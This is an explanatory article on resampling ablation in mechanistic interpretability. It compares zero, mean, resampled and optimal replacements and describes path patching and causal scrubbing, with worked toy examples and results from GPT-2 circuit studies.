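# Resampling ablation tests of whether unexplained network components matter

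## What it means to say that part of a network does not matter

Resampling ablation is an experimental method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how the internal computations of trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers in this field often explain a behaviour by naming a few internal parts that produce it. Such an explanation also implies, usually without stating it, that the rest of the network does not matter for that behaviour. To test this, a researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the outputs of the supposedly unimportant parts with their outputs on a different input, and checks whether the behaviour persists. How to interpret the result depends on what "does not matter" means, because in practice a part can be unimportant in one sense but matter in another.

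### The network as a graph of parts

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

In between, each token position has a vector to which every layer adds something. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the earlier layers have output. A layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head draws information from the vectors at certain positions in the text (it "attends to" them, in the field's term) and adds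 a result at the current position. Then an MLP layer, a small feed-forward network, processes each position by itself and adds its own result. With r for the residual stream and a rescaling step left out, a layer with twelve heads computes

r₁ = r₀ + head₁(r₀) + head₂(r₀) + … + head₁₂(r₀)

r₂ = r₁ + MLP(r₁)

and passes r₂ to the next layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use as a standard specimen, has 12 such layers, hence 144 heads. After the last layer a final matrix converts the total into logits.

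This structure makes it natural to draw the network as a computational graph with a node for each head and each MLP layer. Every node has an edge to every later one, because later nodes take in the accumulated sum. A *component* is a part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit, usually a head or an MLP layer but sometimes a piece of a weight matrix. Its *activation* is the set of numbers it outputs on a given input. Because outputs add, an experimenter can replace one component's activation in the sum with other numbers. The earlier components' contributions stay the same, and the later components compute on the altered total. *Ablation* means overwriting an activation in this way to see how the behaviour degrades.

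### The second half of a circuit claim

A *circuit* is a subset of components and connections that, according to some explanation, produces a given behaviour. Someone who proposes a circuit claims both that it produces the behaviour and that the *unexplained part*, meaning everything the explanation leaves out, is unimportant for that behaviour. Ablation can test either claim, since the behaviour should break down when the circuit is ablated and survive when the unexplained part is ablated. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a circuit complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating every component under consideration, and faithful if ablating its complement preserves performance. *Faithfulness* is a matter of degree, measured by how closely the network with its unexplained part ablated matches the full network.

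Evidence that a circuit matters does not show that the rest of the network is unimportant. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head (a type of head described below) to zero in three language models that had to continue synthetic token sequences. The two smaller models' performance fell to chance. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads did little or no harm, so the damage was specific to induction heads. But the experiment did not test whether the models could still do the task if all the other heads lost their activations at once. A claim that nothing else matters would require showing that they could.

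### Three readings of "does not matter"

When researchers say that a head does not matter for a behaviour, they cannot mean that its activation is *unused*. If it were, nothing downstream would respond to it, and any numbers could replace it. In real networks, overwriting an activation with enormous numbers would destroy the behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research for testing explanations by resampling, sets aside this strongest reading for that reason.

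A weaker claim is that the component is *dispensable*, meaning that the network would still work if the component were deleted. Anyone who wants to prune a network needs to know which components are dispensable. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, overwrites heads with zeros for a similar reason, to see what happens when a whole group of them is turned off.

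Redwood Research instead takes the claim to mean that the activation is *uninformative*. On this reading, the behaviour may well depend on the activation having its usual size and general character, but not on anything in it that varies with the input.

A toy network shows how far these can diverge. It has to report the sign of a number x, which is +1 or −1 equally often. It adds up its components' activations, subtracts 10, and outputs "positive" if the result is above zero. One component, the offset, outputs 10 on every input. Two others, the large signal and the small signal, output 4x and 3x. The result is therefore 7 or −7, and the network is always right. A fourth component, the idle component, outputs 2x, but the sum multiplies its activation by zero. The table gives the network's accuracy after an experimenter overwrites a single component.

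| Component | Overwritten with 1,000 | Overwritten with 0 | Overwritten with its value on a random input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle component | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Offset | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Large signal | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Only the idle component is unused. The offset is uninformative, since it outputs 10 whatever x is, but the network fails without it. With 0 in place of 10, the total is −3 or −17, so every answer comes out "negative". The large signal is informative, but the network still works when it is deleted, because the small signal alone gives the correct sign every time. The intact network does rely on the large signal, though. When the random draw supplies the value for the wrong sign, the large signal's 4 outweighs the small signal's 3 and the answer flips.

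Resampling tests whether an activation is uninformative. It replaces the activation with a value drawn from the component's actual outputs across inputs. This preserves the activation's usual properties and removes only its connection to the current input.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead prefer the question of deletion, which they make precise by asking how well the network could have done on the task if the component had carried no information about the input. They answer it by overwriting the activation with whichever constant does the least damage. For the offset that constant is 10, and the offset then looks dispensable after all. They object that resampling deletes true information and also "spoofs" the later components by feeding them false information, as happens with the large signal. They think only the harm from deletion measures a component's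 importance.

Resampling can insert false information as well as remove the original, which is called spoofing. This is a valid objection to using resampling to rank components by importance, but a much weaker objection to using it to test the claim that a component does not matter. If the behaviour does not use the information an activation carries about the input, inserting false information should do no more harm than removing the original. One kind of spoofing does make the result harder to interpret. A replaced activation can contradict the ones left in place, so that later components receive combinations that never occurred in training. Damage caused this way is weaker evidence that the behaviour used the original information.

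The readings also diverge in real networks. In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) studied how GPT-2 small recalls facts, treating each attention layer and each MLP layer as one component, 24 in all. The first MLP layer ranked ninth by the damage from zeroing. It ranked first on their own measure, which relies on swapping in the activation from a similar prompt, and the mean squared change in the output score was 2.31 times as large under swapping as under zeroing. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", swapping in an activation from a sentence about the Cologne Carnival moved the correct answer from first place to ninety-fifth. The gap can be wider for whole circuits. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), the circuit alone preserved the prediction in 33% of cases when everything else was set to zero, and in 3% when everything else was given resampled activations.

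Whether a component is "uninformative" depends on the choice of inputs. The *clean input* is the one on which the researcher tests the behaviour. The *replacement input*, also called the corrupted or patch input, supplies the substituted activations and comes from a *resampling distribution*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The network's activations on this prompt represent that the sentence is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Activations from "The Louvre is in" differ only in the landmark. A component that represents only the language would therefore appear unimportant, which is the right result if the question is how the network tells one landmark from another.

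### Two running examples

Indirect object identification is the task of finishing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified a circuit that performs this task in GPT-2 small. They generated clean prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one by 3.56 on average, a gap equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

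Their circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. At the second "John", duplicate token heads detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it lowers the attention that later heads pay to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Previous token heads and induction heads provide another route for detecting the repetition, while negative name movers push against the right answer. Backup name movers seemed to take over only when the ordinary name movers were disabled. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers a different account of such compensation. Its intervention could reach ten heads in this circuit, and seven of them responded in proportion to how much of an upstream signal it removed. This looks more like compensation that is always active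 than a backup that switches on when other heads fail.

To ablate the rest of the heads, Wang and colleagues needed replacement prompts with the same grammar but no correct answer. They filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Because no name repeats, nothing in the prompt indicates which name should come next, but the activations still encode that a name should. The team used mean ablation, replacing each activation with its average over these prompts rather than its value on a single sampled prompt. They left every MLP layer intact. The network could no longer do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, so their claim of unimportance covers only the other attention heads.

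The induction head, a simpler mechanism, continues a repeated pattern: after "A B … A" it raises the probability of "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a pair of heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of B records that A came just before. When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit of the token there. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that one layer would not be enough, because B and the second A share no information until the earlier head has moved some. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads work even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics about which words usually follow which don't help. Induction heads are a convenient test case for resampling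 because the explanation specifies which facts about the text they should depend on: the current token and the token before each earlier position.

### Measuring what an ablation costs

Accuracy is too coarse for most of these tests, so researchers use graded measures. In the toy network, resampling the small signal leaves every answer right, even though the magnitude of the total falls from 7 to 1 whenever the resampled value has the wrong sign.

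*Loss* is the quantity that training minimises. For a single prediction, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct token. If the correct token is "Mary" and an ablation cuts its probability from 0.8 to 0.4, the loss rises from 0.22 to 0.92.

*Logit difference recovered* is the usual score for the indirect object task. It is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name in the ablated network, as a percentage of the same difference in the full network. The percentage is negative if the ablated network gives the wrong name the higher logit, and it can exceed 100%. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside their circuit, the average difference fell by 0.46, from 3.56 to about 3.10, so 87% was recovered. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later found, in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, that this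 figure depends heavily on the details of the ablation.

*KL divergence* compares the two networks' whole output distributions. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over every possible next token, where p is the token's probability in the full network and q is its probability in the ablated one. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" 0.8 and "John" 0.2, and the ablated one gives them 0.4 and 0.1, with the remaining half spread over other words. The odds between the two names have not changed, so the logit difference recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.69. The two measures also disagree when an ablation makes the network more confident of the right name, as can happen if a circuit leaves out the negative name movers. The logit difference recovered then exceeds 100%, while the KL divergence is above zero, as it is for any other change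 to the output distribution.

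## Zero, mean and resampled replacements

An experimenter who overwrites an activation has to choose what to write in its place. Let a(x) be a component's activation on the clean input x, and let M(x, v) be the network's output on x after the experimenter has overwritten that activation with v. The intact network's output is then M(x, a(x)), and the three usual ablations are:

- **Zero ablation:** M(x, 0).
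- **Mean ablation:** M(x, μ), where μ is the average of a(x′) over a chosen set of inputs x′.
- **Resample ablation:** M(x, a(x′)), where x′ is a single replacement input, drawn at random and independently of x.

Any activation is the sum of its mean and a deviation that depends on the input, a(x) = μ + d(x). Zero ablation deletes both terms, as *Thinking Sparks!* points out, while mean ablation keeps μ and deletes d(x). Resample ablation keeps μ and replaces d(x) with d(x′), the deviation for another input. In the earlier toy network, the offset is always 10, so mean and resample ablation leave it unchanged. The large signal is 4 or −4 with mean 0, so zero and mean ablation both set it to 0.

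Mean ablation can use one mean pooled over all the token positions in a text or a separate mean for each position. Resampling can use a random replacement input or a fixed partner for each clean input, usually the same sentence with a name or number changed. Researchers call the paired version counterfactual or interchange ablation. Li and Janson classify it as only a partial ablation, because a partner that shares most of its words with the clean input can preserve information about that input.

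### Redwood Research's case for resampling

Redwood Research gives three reasons for not using zeros or means to test whether a component matters. One is that they take the network outside the distribution of its normal activations. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and its values over many inputs form a ring. A resampled value always lies on the ring, but the mean lies at the centre. The activation never falls there, so training never shaped how later components respond to that value. Zero is usually just as arbitrary. It is slightly easier to defend if the network was trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, though Redwood Research adds that it is rarely clear how a network handles dropout internally.

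This advantage holds for one activation on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily it disappears when an experimenter replaces only part of an activation. Suppose the normal values fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. The same thing can happen when an experimenter resamples one head and leaves the other 143 alone. Li and Janson argue that almost any intervention produces a combination the network would never produce by itself, because the activations inside a network nearly determine one another.

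Redwood Research also objects that constants can shift measured performance in either direction. For example, a model that predicts a quantity may have a component that is unimportant on the data under study. Suppose that setting the component to its mean, a value it never normally takes, raises the prediction by 1. On inputs where the prediction is already 2 too high, mean ablation increases the error to 3, so the component looks useful. On inputs where the prediction is 2 too low, the error falls to 1, so the component looks harmful. Resampling avoids both mistakes because the values the component actually takes on this data all leave the prediction unchanged.

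The remaining objection is that a constant replacement removes variation the network may rely on. Redwood Research's example is a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, trained with dropout. It normally computes its output from M1 and M2, but if dropout sets M2 to zero, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If M2's mean is also zero, then zero-ablating or mean-ablating M2 triggers the switch to M3. Performance hardly drops, and the experimenter concludes that M2 was doing nothing. Resampling M2 instead gives the model a normal-looking signal from the wrong input, which the model uses, so performance drops substantially. Redwood Research concedes that the example is somewhat unrealistic.

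Li and Janson draw the opposite conclusion from dropout. They argue that a network trained with it has learned to treat zero as a sign that a component is absent, so zero ablation accurately measures how much deleting the component harms performance. Both sides are right about the question they address. The model can do without M2, but M2 still carries information, so an explanation that omits it is wrong about how the model works.

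Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give a more direct reply in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 Python-completion tasks. They set everything outside the circuit to its mean over the pretraining data. They argue that unnatural activations matter only if the circuit depends on the parts it supposedly does not need, and that even then these activations should hurt performance much more often than help it. Mean ablation would therefore tend to make a circuit look worse than it is, which is safer than making it look better. They also checked that ablating the circuit itself ruined performance, which they say reduces the risk from the loss of variation but does not eliminate it.

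That check would not catch the mistake about M2. Mean ablation leaves M1 and M3 as the circuit, and ablating those two would also ruin performance because the model needs M1. Gao and colleagues also report that in early experiments, working circuits were much harder to find when the parts outside the circuit took values drawn from the pretraining data.

### What resampling measures

A small calculation shows how much the scores from mean and resample ablation can differ. Suppose the unexplained activation u is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0, and we score each ablation by the mean squared change in the output.

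Suppose first that the network's output is u itself. Mean ablation always makes the output 0, which is wrong by 1, so the mean squared error is 1. Resampling draws the right sign half the time and is otherwise wrong by 2, so the mean squared error is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2.

If the output is instead u², the intact network outputs 1 on every input, and resampling u doesn't change that, so the error is 0. Mean ablation sets u to 0, which changes the output to 0 and gives an error of 1. Mean ablation therefore gives this network, whose output never varies with u, the same score as a network whose output depends entirely on u.

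The resampling scores of 2 and 0 are instances of a general result. Let w be everything else that affects the output, let f(w, u) be the output, and assume that u is independent of w. Resampling substitutes u′, an independent draw from the distribution of u. Hold w fixed and let m(w) be the average output over all values of u. The change in the output is

f(w, u) − f(w, u′) = [f(w, u) − m(w)] − [f(w, u′) − m(w)].

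Each bracket has an average of zero, and the two are independent of each other, so their product also averages zero. Squaring the difference and taking the average therefore leaves the variance of the first bracket plus the variance of the second. These variances are equal, because u and u′ have the same distribution. Averaging over w gives

E[(f(w, u) − f(w, u′))²] = 2 E[Var(f(w, u) | w)].

The conditional variance on the right is how much the output varies with u when everything else stays fixed. It is also the smallest mean squared error achievable by predicting the output from w alone. Resampling measures twice this quantity. The result is zero only if u makes no difference to the output, except in cases of probability zero.

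Guo and colleagues use the same relation to put components on a common scale, dividing the mean squared change by twice the variance of the intact network's output. Under the assumptions above, the result is the Sobol index, a standard quantity in sensitivity analysis that runs from 0 for an input with no influence to 1 for an input that accounts for all the variation. Guo and colleagues treat an estimate above 1 as a warning that the swaps have pushed the network outside its normal range.

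The corresponding formula for mean ablation has two terms:

E[(f(w, u) − f(w, μ))²] = E[Var(f(w, u) | w)] + E[(m(w) − f(w, μ))²].

The second term is the gap between the average output and the output at the average activation. In the first toy network the terms are 1 and 0, and in the second they are 0 and 1. If the output is linear in u, the second term is zero and mean ablation gives exactly half the resampling score. A similar effect may explain part of the extra difficulty Gao and colleagues had with resampled values, although they measured a different kind of loss.

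The formula also implies that, if u is independent of the rest, the mean-ablation score is never less than half the resampling score. Mean ablation can then wrongly flag a component as important, but it cannot miss one that the network uses. M2 goes undetected because M3 carries the same information, so M2 is not independent of the rest. Such dependence is normal in real networks, since all the components compute from the same text. The resampling score is then no longer exactly twice the conditional variance, because it also includes the effect of pairing w with values of u that do not normally occur with it.

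### The case against resampling

Replacing u with a constant raises the first toy network's loss by 1, because the network no longer has any information about the sign. Resampling u raises the loss by 2, because half the time the network receives the wrong sign and uses it. Li and Janson call the additional damage spoofing.

With other measures, the additional damage can be unlimited. Li and Janson describe a classifier that has only two possible inputs, relies entirely on one component to tell them apart, and gives the correct label a probability of 1. A sensible output without the component's information would give each label a probability of 0.5, and its KL divergence from the original output would be 0.69. If the classifier instead receives the component's activation from the other input, it gives the correct label a probability of 0, and the divergence is infinite.

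*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares zero ablation, mean ablation and paired replacement on the top 0.1% of neurons for each of four types of task in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Paired replacement reduced accuracy the most, which the researchers had expected because the replaced activations push the model towards a wrong answer. All three methods still showed the same pattern of specialisation.

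### Optimal ablation

*Optimal ablation*, Li and Janson's method of overwriting with the least damaging constant, replaces the activation with

a* = the value of v that minimises E[L(M(X, v), M(X, a(X)))],

where X is a random input from the task and L measures the difference between the ablated and the original output. They usually use KL divergence. No formula gives a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

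The constant a* gives the lowest expected loss of any replacement that carries no information about the clean input. The expected loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses that its possible values would give as constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of those losses. Li and Janson conclude that any damage from zero, mean or resample ablation beyond the damage from a* must be spoofing, because a* removes just as much information. If the loss is squared error and the output is linear in the activation, with coefficients that do not depend on the activation, the best constant is the mean.

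The following table adds optimal ablation to the toy cases, with squared error as the loss. The last row simplifies the dropout example. In it, a second component holds a copy of u, and the network uses that copy only when the first component's value is 0.

| Output of the network | Mean ablation of u | Resample ablation of u | Optimal ablation of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| u² | 1 | 0 | 0 |
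| u, or the copy of u if the first reads 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Optimal ablation avoids the false alarm about u² because the replacement constant can be 1 or −1 instead of the mean. It does not detect the use of u in the last row, because the best constant is the one that activates the backup.

Li and Janson's main comparison covers every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. Optimal ablation also ranked the components most similarly to paired replacement, which they regard as the best of the earlier measures. Its rank correlation with paired replacement was 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

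The differences were also large for whole circuits. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling. Li and Janson say that this gives a more accurate picture of how much a small part of the network can explain. But their theorem guarantees that optimal ablation scores a given circuit at least as well as random resampling does, so the low divergences are not independent evidence that the circuits are right. They acknowledge that the method may activate mechanisms the intact network did not use for the task, but they think this unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant alternatives would waste capacity. The constant can also still give the network misleading information if every possible value of the activation conveys strong information about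 the input.

Later use of optimal ablation has been limited, partly because it takes so much computation. Every candidate circuit needs its own constants, which rules out search methods that test connections one at a time. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried a version that takes less computation, in which they learned the constants separately and then used them to rank connections. They found that even this took too much computation for the larger models. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where a perfect score is 0, circuits found with optimal constants scored 0.30, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.03 for paired replacements. This is weak evidence against optimal ablation, because the benchmark scores all circuits using paired replacements and, as Mueller and colleagues note, that favours circuits found in the same way.

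### Current practice

Studies from 2025 and 2026 do not all use the same replacement, though paired resampling is common in circuit research. Mueller and colleagues pair every clean input with a fixed partner, citing the argument that components should take only values they would really produce. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, and it also replaces activations outside its circuits with those from a paired prompt.

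Mean ablation is still used. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies it to every neuron outside a circuit. Gao and colleagues prefer it to paired replacement, which swaps activations between two prompts, because paired replacement can miss gaps in a circuit. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair always use the same variable name, so swapping activations leaves the name intact and the test cannot detect that a circuit lacks the parts that copy it. They found that paired replacement made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

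Zero ablation is now used mostly to measure the damage from removing part of a network. *Thinking Sparks!* kept it partly because the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also used it to remove circuits from five models. They call zero an arbitrary value, so they repeated the experiments with means. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 at their main setting.

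Such close agreement is unusual in tests that ablate everything outside a circuit. In *Circuit Condensation*, some circuits found with paired replacements scored 0.00 when the researchers switched to mean ablation, while another circuit for the same task in a different model still scored 0.92. They suggest that the choice of replacement matters more as researchers ablate more connections.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, under resampling, circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model (p ≤ 0.028), but under mean ablation it was significant in none. Zero ablation eliminated the advantage and reduced the accuracy of circuits in the larger models to 2% or less. The researchers conclude that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation. In the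 larger models, however, the shared core of the circuits had almost no accuracy left under mean ablation, which makes that comparison less informative.

The choice of replacement can matter even for single heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether the effect of ablating each head alone can identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, zero ablation scored 0.603, resampling 0.691 and mean ablation 0.753. Resampling did not beat mean ablation, which is consistent with the dropout example. There, resampling M2 shows that the model uses it, but resampling M3 alone changes nothing because the model doesn't use M3 while M2 is working.

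## Path patching and the test of routes through a network

Overwriting a head's activation changes the input of every later component, because they all read from the same residual stream. If the behaviour breaks, the experimenter learns that something downstream depended on the head, but not what. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that this kind of ablation can't distinguish. Component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's activation and amplifies or partly cancels the effect. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing A's direct contribution to the output while B still receives A's original activation, which has an effect only in the second arrangement.

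*Path patching* is resample ablation applied to chosen routes through a network. Wang and colleagues introduced it to find the indirect object circuit. They chose a sender head and a receiver, and replaced the sender's activation only along routes to the receiver that passed through no other head. With the logits as the receiver, replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) sharply reduced the logit difference, and the team called these heads name movers. Replacing head 10.7 or 11.10 increased it, and they called these negative name movers. They then took the name movers as receivers, looked for heads that influenced where the name movers attend, and found the four S-inhibition heads.

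### Nodes, edges and paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes from input to output. Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running total:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times in this formula, once for each path from input to output. The difficulty is that f₀ has only one activation, which goes both to f₁ and straight to the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by rewriting the network as a tree. Wherever a result has more than one destination, they copy it, along with everything that went into computing it, so that each destination has a copy of its own. Each path then starts from its own copy of the input:

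output = f₁(f₀(x₄) + x₃) + f₀(x₂) + x₁

If all four copies have the same value, the network is equivalent to the original. An experimenter can also give some copies the clean input and the others a replacement input.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. On the clean input 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12, and on the replacement input 2, it is 36 + 4 + 2 = 42. The table gives the output when only one path receives the replacement input.

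| Path that receives the replacement input | Output | Change from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| x → output | 13 | 1 |
| x → f₀ → output | 14 | 2 |
| x → f₁ → output | 19 | 7 |
| x → f₀ → f₁ → output | 28 | 16 |

Ablating the *node* f₀ changes both paths that pass through it, and the output becomes 30. Ablating the *edge* from f₀ to f₁ changes only what f₁ receives from f₀, and the output becomes 28. Here that edge lies on a single *path*, so ablating the edge has the same effect as ablating the path. In a deeper network the effects usually differ. With a third layer, for example, the edge from f₀ to f₁ would lie on one path that continues through the new layer and another that skips it. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) object in *IPE* that methods that score edges one by one mix the effects of all the paths that share an edge.

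### Testing a set of important paths

A hypothesis in this framework is a set of paths that matter, with the implication that all the others do not. It names no role for any component, which is what causal scrubbing adds. Suppose someone suspects that f₁ makes no use of f₀'s result. The path x → f₀ → f₁ → output is then unimportant and the other three are important. The test has four steps:

1. Draw a clean input and a replacement input, here 1 and 2.
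2. Run the original network on the clean input, which gives 12.
3. Run the tree with the clean input on every important path and the replacement input on every other path, which gives f₁(4 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 28.
4. Measure the difference between the two outputs, here 16.

If the hypothesis were right, the difference would be zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues repeat this over many pairs of inputs and call the mean the *average unexplained effect*:

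AUE = E[δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′))]

G is the original network, G_H is the tree with the replacement input x′ on the unimportant paths, and δ is a measure of difference, such as KL divergence or the absolute difference in loss. The *average total effect* (ATE), E[δ(G(x), G(x′))], is the effect of putting the replacement input on every path. The *proportion explained* is 1 − AUE/ATE, where AUE is the average unexplained effect. For the single pair above, it is 1 − 16/30, or 47%. A rival hypothesis, that f₀ matters only through f₁, leaves an unexplained effect of 2 and scores 93%. Ablating all of f₀ could not have distinguished these two hypotheses. The proportion can fall below zero because the replacements a bad hypothesis allows can have a larger effect than replacing the entire input.

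All the unimportant paths receive the same replacement input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of three components that compute the same function and a fourth that averages their results. With a shared replacement, the average is a value the network produces on some input, whereas three separate replacements may give an average that it never produces. Sharing also affects which hypotheses pass. If f₀(x) = −x, the paths x → f₀ → output and x → output each change the output when ablated alone, but when both are ablated with a shared replacement, their effects cancel and the pair counts as unimportant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think this is the right result, as long as the claim covers only inputs on which the two paths cancel.

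### Refining the account of induction heads

The main experiment tested the standard explanation of induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLP layers. Head 0.0 attended mostly to the previous token, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 behaved like induction heads. The data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 held-out web texts, and δ was the absolute difference in loss at each token. Treating every path through the two induction heads as unimportant changed the loss by 0.702 on average. A change of this size counts as 0% explained, so the percentages below measure how much of the induction heads' effect a hypothesis explains, rather than how much of the whole network's behaviour.

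An attention head has three inputs. It compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each earlier position to determine where to attend, and copies the *value* from there. In the pattern "A B … A", the standard explanation predicts that an induction head's query depends only on the second A, its value only on B, and its key at B only on what the previous token head wrote there. The first hypothesis therefore kept the direct paths from the second A to the query and from B to the value, and the paths to the key through head 0.0, the previous token head.

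The initial hypothesis did badly. Tested alone, the value part scored 64.1%, the query part 48.7% and the key part 53.3%, and all three together explained only 28.2%. The researchers then revised the hypothesis three times.

| Hypothesis | Main change | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Direct paths to query and value; head 0.0 to key | 28.2% |
| Positional | Routes from the same tokens through all first-layer heads | 48.6% |
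| Long | Up to three recent tokens for the query and key | 55.2% |
| Final | Direct and first-layer routes from each earlier token to head 1.5's key | 73.5% |

The first revision was based on the attention patterns. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, so their outputs carry a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads could have learned to use. Adding those routes raised the value score to 86.2% and the query score to 72.6%, but the key score only to 55.8%. The low key score suggested that the key also used tokens further back. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, which would let the network match a longer pattern such as "A₁ A₂ B … A₁ A₂".

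For the last revision, the researchers looked at individual tokens and found that replacing the network's unexplained paths gave unusually high loss on words that had already appeared in the text, such as "Newport" in an article about a musician who had played at two Newport festivals. They proposed that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning that it attends to words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding words match. The results support this: the Long hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction helps (0.219 unexplained against a baseline of 0.907), but about 46% on uncommon tokens that repeat an earlier one (0.777 against 1.444).

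The hypothesis that every path matters scores 100% by definition, so the improvement from 28.2% to 73.5% is not in itself evidence for the final account. The low first score does show that the textbook mechanism is only part of what these heads do, and the later gains are informative because they came from specific additions that the attention patterns had suggested in advance. About a quarter of the effect remains unexplained.

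### Which heads in GPT-2 use a number

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also gave GPT-2 prompts of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", with N from 0 to 100. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number, or a round one. To find the heads that use the value of N, they tested each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads separately, treating all paths through that head as unimportant and the MLP layers and other heads as important. The replacement prompt was the same sentence with a different number. They measured the mean KL divergence over 100 pairs.

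A comparison test corrupted the input with random noise. Noise on the paths through head 5.6 reduced the probability that the continuation was a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, and noise on the paths through head 6.1 reduced it to 83.9%. Swapping in a different number left it at 88.0% and 88.3%, respectively. These heads probably help the model detect that a number has just appeared, whatever its value. With all heads tested at once, the probability fell to 26.9% under noise and stayed at 88.1% under the swap. Every replacement prompt contained a number, so the swap tested only whether the heads use the number's value.

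The researchers then built a hypothesis automatically by adding heads in order of their individual KL divergence. Heads 9.1 and 8.8 alone explained 72.8% of the effect, and eight heads explained 98.0%. This result is much sparser than the one for induction heads, but the claim is also much narrower because it concerns one sentence with one varying slot.

### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

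All these experiments start from a run on the clean input and insert activations from a replacement input, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *noising*. The reverse, *denoising*, starts from a run on the replacement input and inserts clean activations to see which ones restore the behaviour. Noising a component tests whether its clean activation is necessary for the behaviour, and denoising tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore it.

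Corrupting a component (noising) and restoring it (denoising) can give completely different answers about whether it matters. Suppose component C works only if A and B both carry the right information. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Restoring either one alone has no effect, because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, as with a head and its backup, corrupting A or B alone does no damage, while restoring either is enough to recover the behaviour.

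*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that outputs a + b − ab. Ablating the path from a through the product by setting it to zero changes the output by ab. If every path starts at zero, restoring only that path changes nothing, because the other factor of the product is still zero.

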